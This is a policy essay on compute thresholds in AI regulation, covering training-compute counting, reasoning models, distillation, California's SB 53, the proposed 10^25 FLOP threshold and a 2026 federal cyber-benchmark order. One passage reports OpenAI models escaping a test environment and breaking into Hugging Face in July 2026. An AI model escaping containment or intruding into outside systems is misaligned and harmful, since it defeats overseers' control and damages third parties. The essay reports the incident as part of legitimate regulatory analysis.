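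Heim and Koessler give other reasons to raise a threshold over time. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, or society may get better at coping with the attacks and accidents these models cause. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies can also train models that cross a fixed threshold, and each extra company makes the rule more costly to run.

One possible fix is to regulate "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the training methods. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk, but much harder to measure. Based on the estimates above, the correction after two years could be a factor of anywhere from 1 to 2,500, and companies and regulators would have good reason to argue about it.

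### Post-training, thinking time and distillation

Improvement averaged sixfold a year, but reasoning models brought a sudden gain that weakened the link between training compute and capability in a different way.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They argued that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to a model's compute, and that the most they knew of for a general-purpose model was 14 percent. They added that developers fine-tune the same model many times, so counting every round would be a nuisance. But they also cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

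OpenAI's o1 was at the top of that range or above it. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28. At their average slope, getting the same gain from extra compute alone would have taken:

e^(0.51 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 21 times as much

Using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, that is about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times the threshold. The slopes of the separate Llama families give multiples from 13 to 70, and even the lowest would put the equivalent model at almost five times the threshold. This calculation is rough, and it counts any other improvements OpenAI made between the two models as gains from reinforcement learning. It still suggests that o1 performed like a model trained with well over 10^26 FLOP, though its actual compute was probably below the threshold.

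BIS was right to include post-training in its draft rule, since developers have put far more compute into it since 2024. But including it wouldn't have put o1 or DeepSeek-R1 over the threshold. The threshold counts all operations equally, while those spent on reinforcement learning produced unusually large capability gains per operation.

A training threshold also doesn't count the extra compute that reasoning models use each time they answer. At its "high" setting, which makes the model think longest, o3-mini scores almost four points above GPT-4.5 on the index, although it probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Anyone with enough chips can add capability this way after training. The order's separate rule on large clusters partly covered this gap, because companies use clusters to run models as well as to train them.

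The second stage can address this only for models that the first filter has picked out. Heim and Koessler sensibly recommend that testers apply fine-tuning and other enhancements at that stage, so that the tests bring out everything a model can do.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, causes a related problem. The small model gains some of the large one's ability without most of its training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the compute of the final training run may explain little of what such a model can do.

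Suppose a company trained a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then used it to teach a small one with 10^25 FLOP. Under the executive order, the company would have reported the large model, so the government would at least have known where the small one came from. If a second company had distilled the large model through its public interface, nothing would have linked the new model to a reported run. A recital (an explanatory passage before the legal text) in the EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

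### California's version of the threshold

Eight months after Trump revoked the order, California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which defines any model above it as a frontier model. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the compute total includes both the original run and later training, even when the developer starts from an earlier model. This settles the question BIS left open. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

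The law also limits its heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the compute threshold doesn't have to exclude small companies.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers. Lawmakers removed that power, so the threshold can change only if the legislature passes a new law. Instead, the Department of Technology sends lawmakers recommendations once a year. The first are due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none filed so far.

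Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, presents the yearly review as protection against "scope creep", because cheaper computing will push more models over a fixed number. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also approves of the law's limited reach, provided the state keeps its definition of "frontier" current. Neither seems to raise the possibility that leading models would stay below the number. Yet Anthropic's disclosure shows that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 did, so they are not frontier models under California's definition.

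The first big test of California's SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's "reporting threshold". Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has since said that a state review found the compute threshold alone left such incidents out of scope.

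That is a reason to doubt the threshold, but the evidence is incomplete. "Reporting threshold" could refer to the amount of compute or the seriousness of the harm, and OpenAI hasn't said how much compute the models took. If it was less than 10^26 FLOP, the definition excluded them. If it was more, the problem was in another part of the law, and lowering the compute threshold would not have fixed it.

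*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models while developers are still training or evaluating them. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing at the time. The Biden order's reporting duty had applied to models at that stage.

McCandlish probably meant the report that California's Government Operations Agency published in November 2026. The proposals at the top of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) call for baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to order an emergency shutdown. They don't include a new compute figure. If "all" is literal, some of the new rules would apply regardless of how much compute a developer had used.

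The choice also matters outside California. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The paper lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the law works for years.

### The dispute over 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for a federal law, the same number the EU uses. In January 2025, that would have covered o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and most other leading American models. DeepSeek-R1 would still have been below it by a factor of about three.

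David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times more. The rule would therefore also cover developers of much weaker systems. Large companies such as Anthropic could absorb the cost more easily than small ones, so the rule could give them an advantage over smaller rivals.

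The first part of this objection has not held up well. The largest publicly known training run, Grok 4's, used about 50 times the proposed threshold, and some of Anthropic's frontier models used less than ten times the threshold. Sacks was comparing the proposal with the models trained on the most compute, but a safety law most needs to cover the most capable models.

His point about cost doesn't depend on that comparison. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup could pay. How much the rule would hurt small companies depends on what it required. A short notice to the government would be a minor expense after a $14 million training run, but repeated outside testing might not be. Congress could also copy California's revenue test and exempt small developers from the costlier duties.

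A bigger weakness of the proposal is that its effect would be temporary. If methods become six times more efficient each year, they offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months. A threshold of 10^25 adopted at the end of 2026 would, by early 2028, cover only models as capable as those that 10^26 covers now. Anthropic's threshold would need regular reductions to keep covering models of the same capability, and each reduction would bring in smaller companies and restart the argument with Sacks.

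### The federal test of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, identifies "covered frontier models" by a classified cyber benchmark instead of compute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

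Measuring capability directly avoids most of the problems described above, because a model's score doesn't depend on whether its skill came from reinforcement learning, distillation, long thinking or a huge training run. On a general capability test, o1 would have ranked above GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

The new test covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might not qualify. It also can't assess models that a company has planned but not yet trained, and covering those was the main strength of the Biden rule. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns that coverage will suffer if major developers decline to take part or if agencies draw the criteria too narrowly.

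The federal approach also complicates California's review. The California Department of Technology must recommend a definition that is simple, that outsiders can verify, and that lets developers know before training whether the law will apply to them. A count of operations meets these criteria fairly well, but a classified benchmark meets none of them. The department must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation, to the extent that it fits the state law's purposes. An executive order with a voluntary program may not count as federal law or regulation, but if Congress wrote the cyber benchmark into law, California would have to decide whether it could adopt a test that its own developers are not allowed to see.
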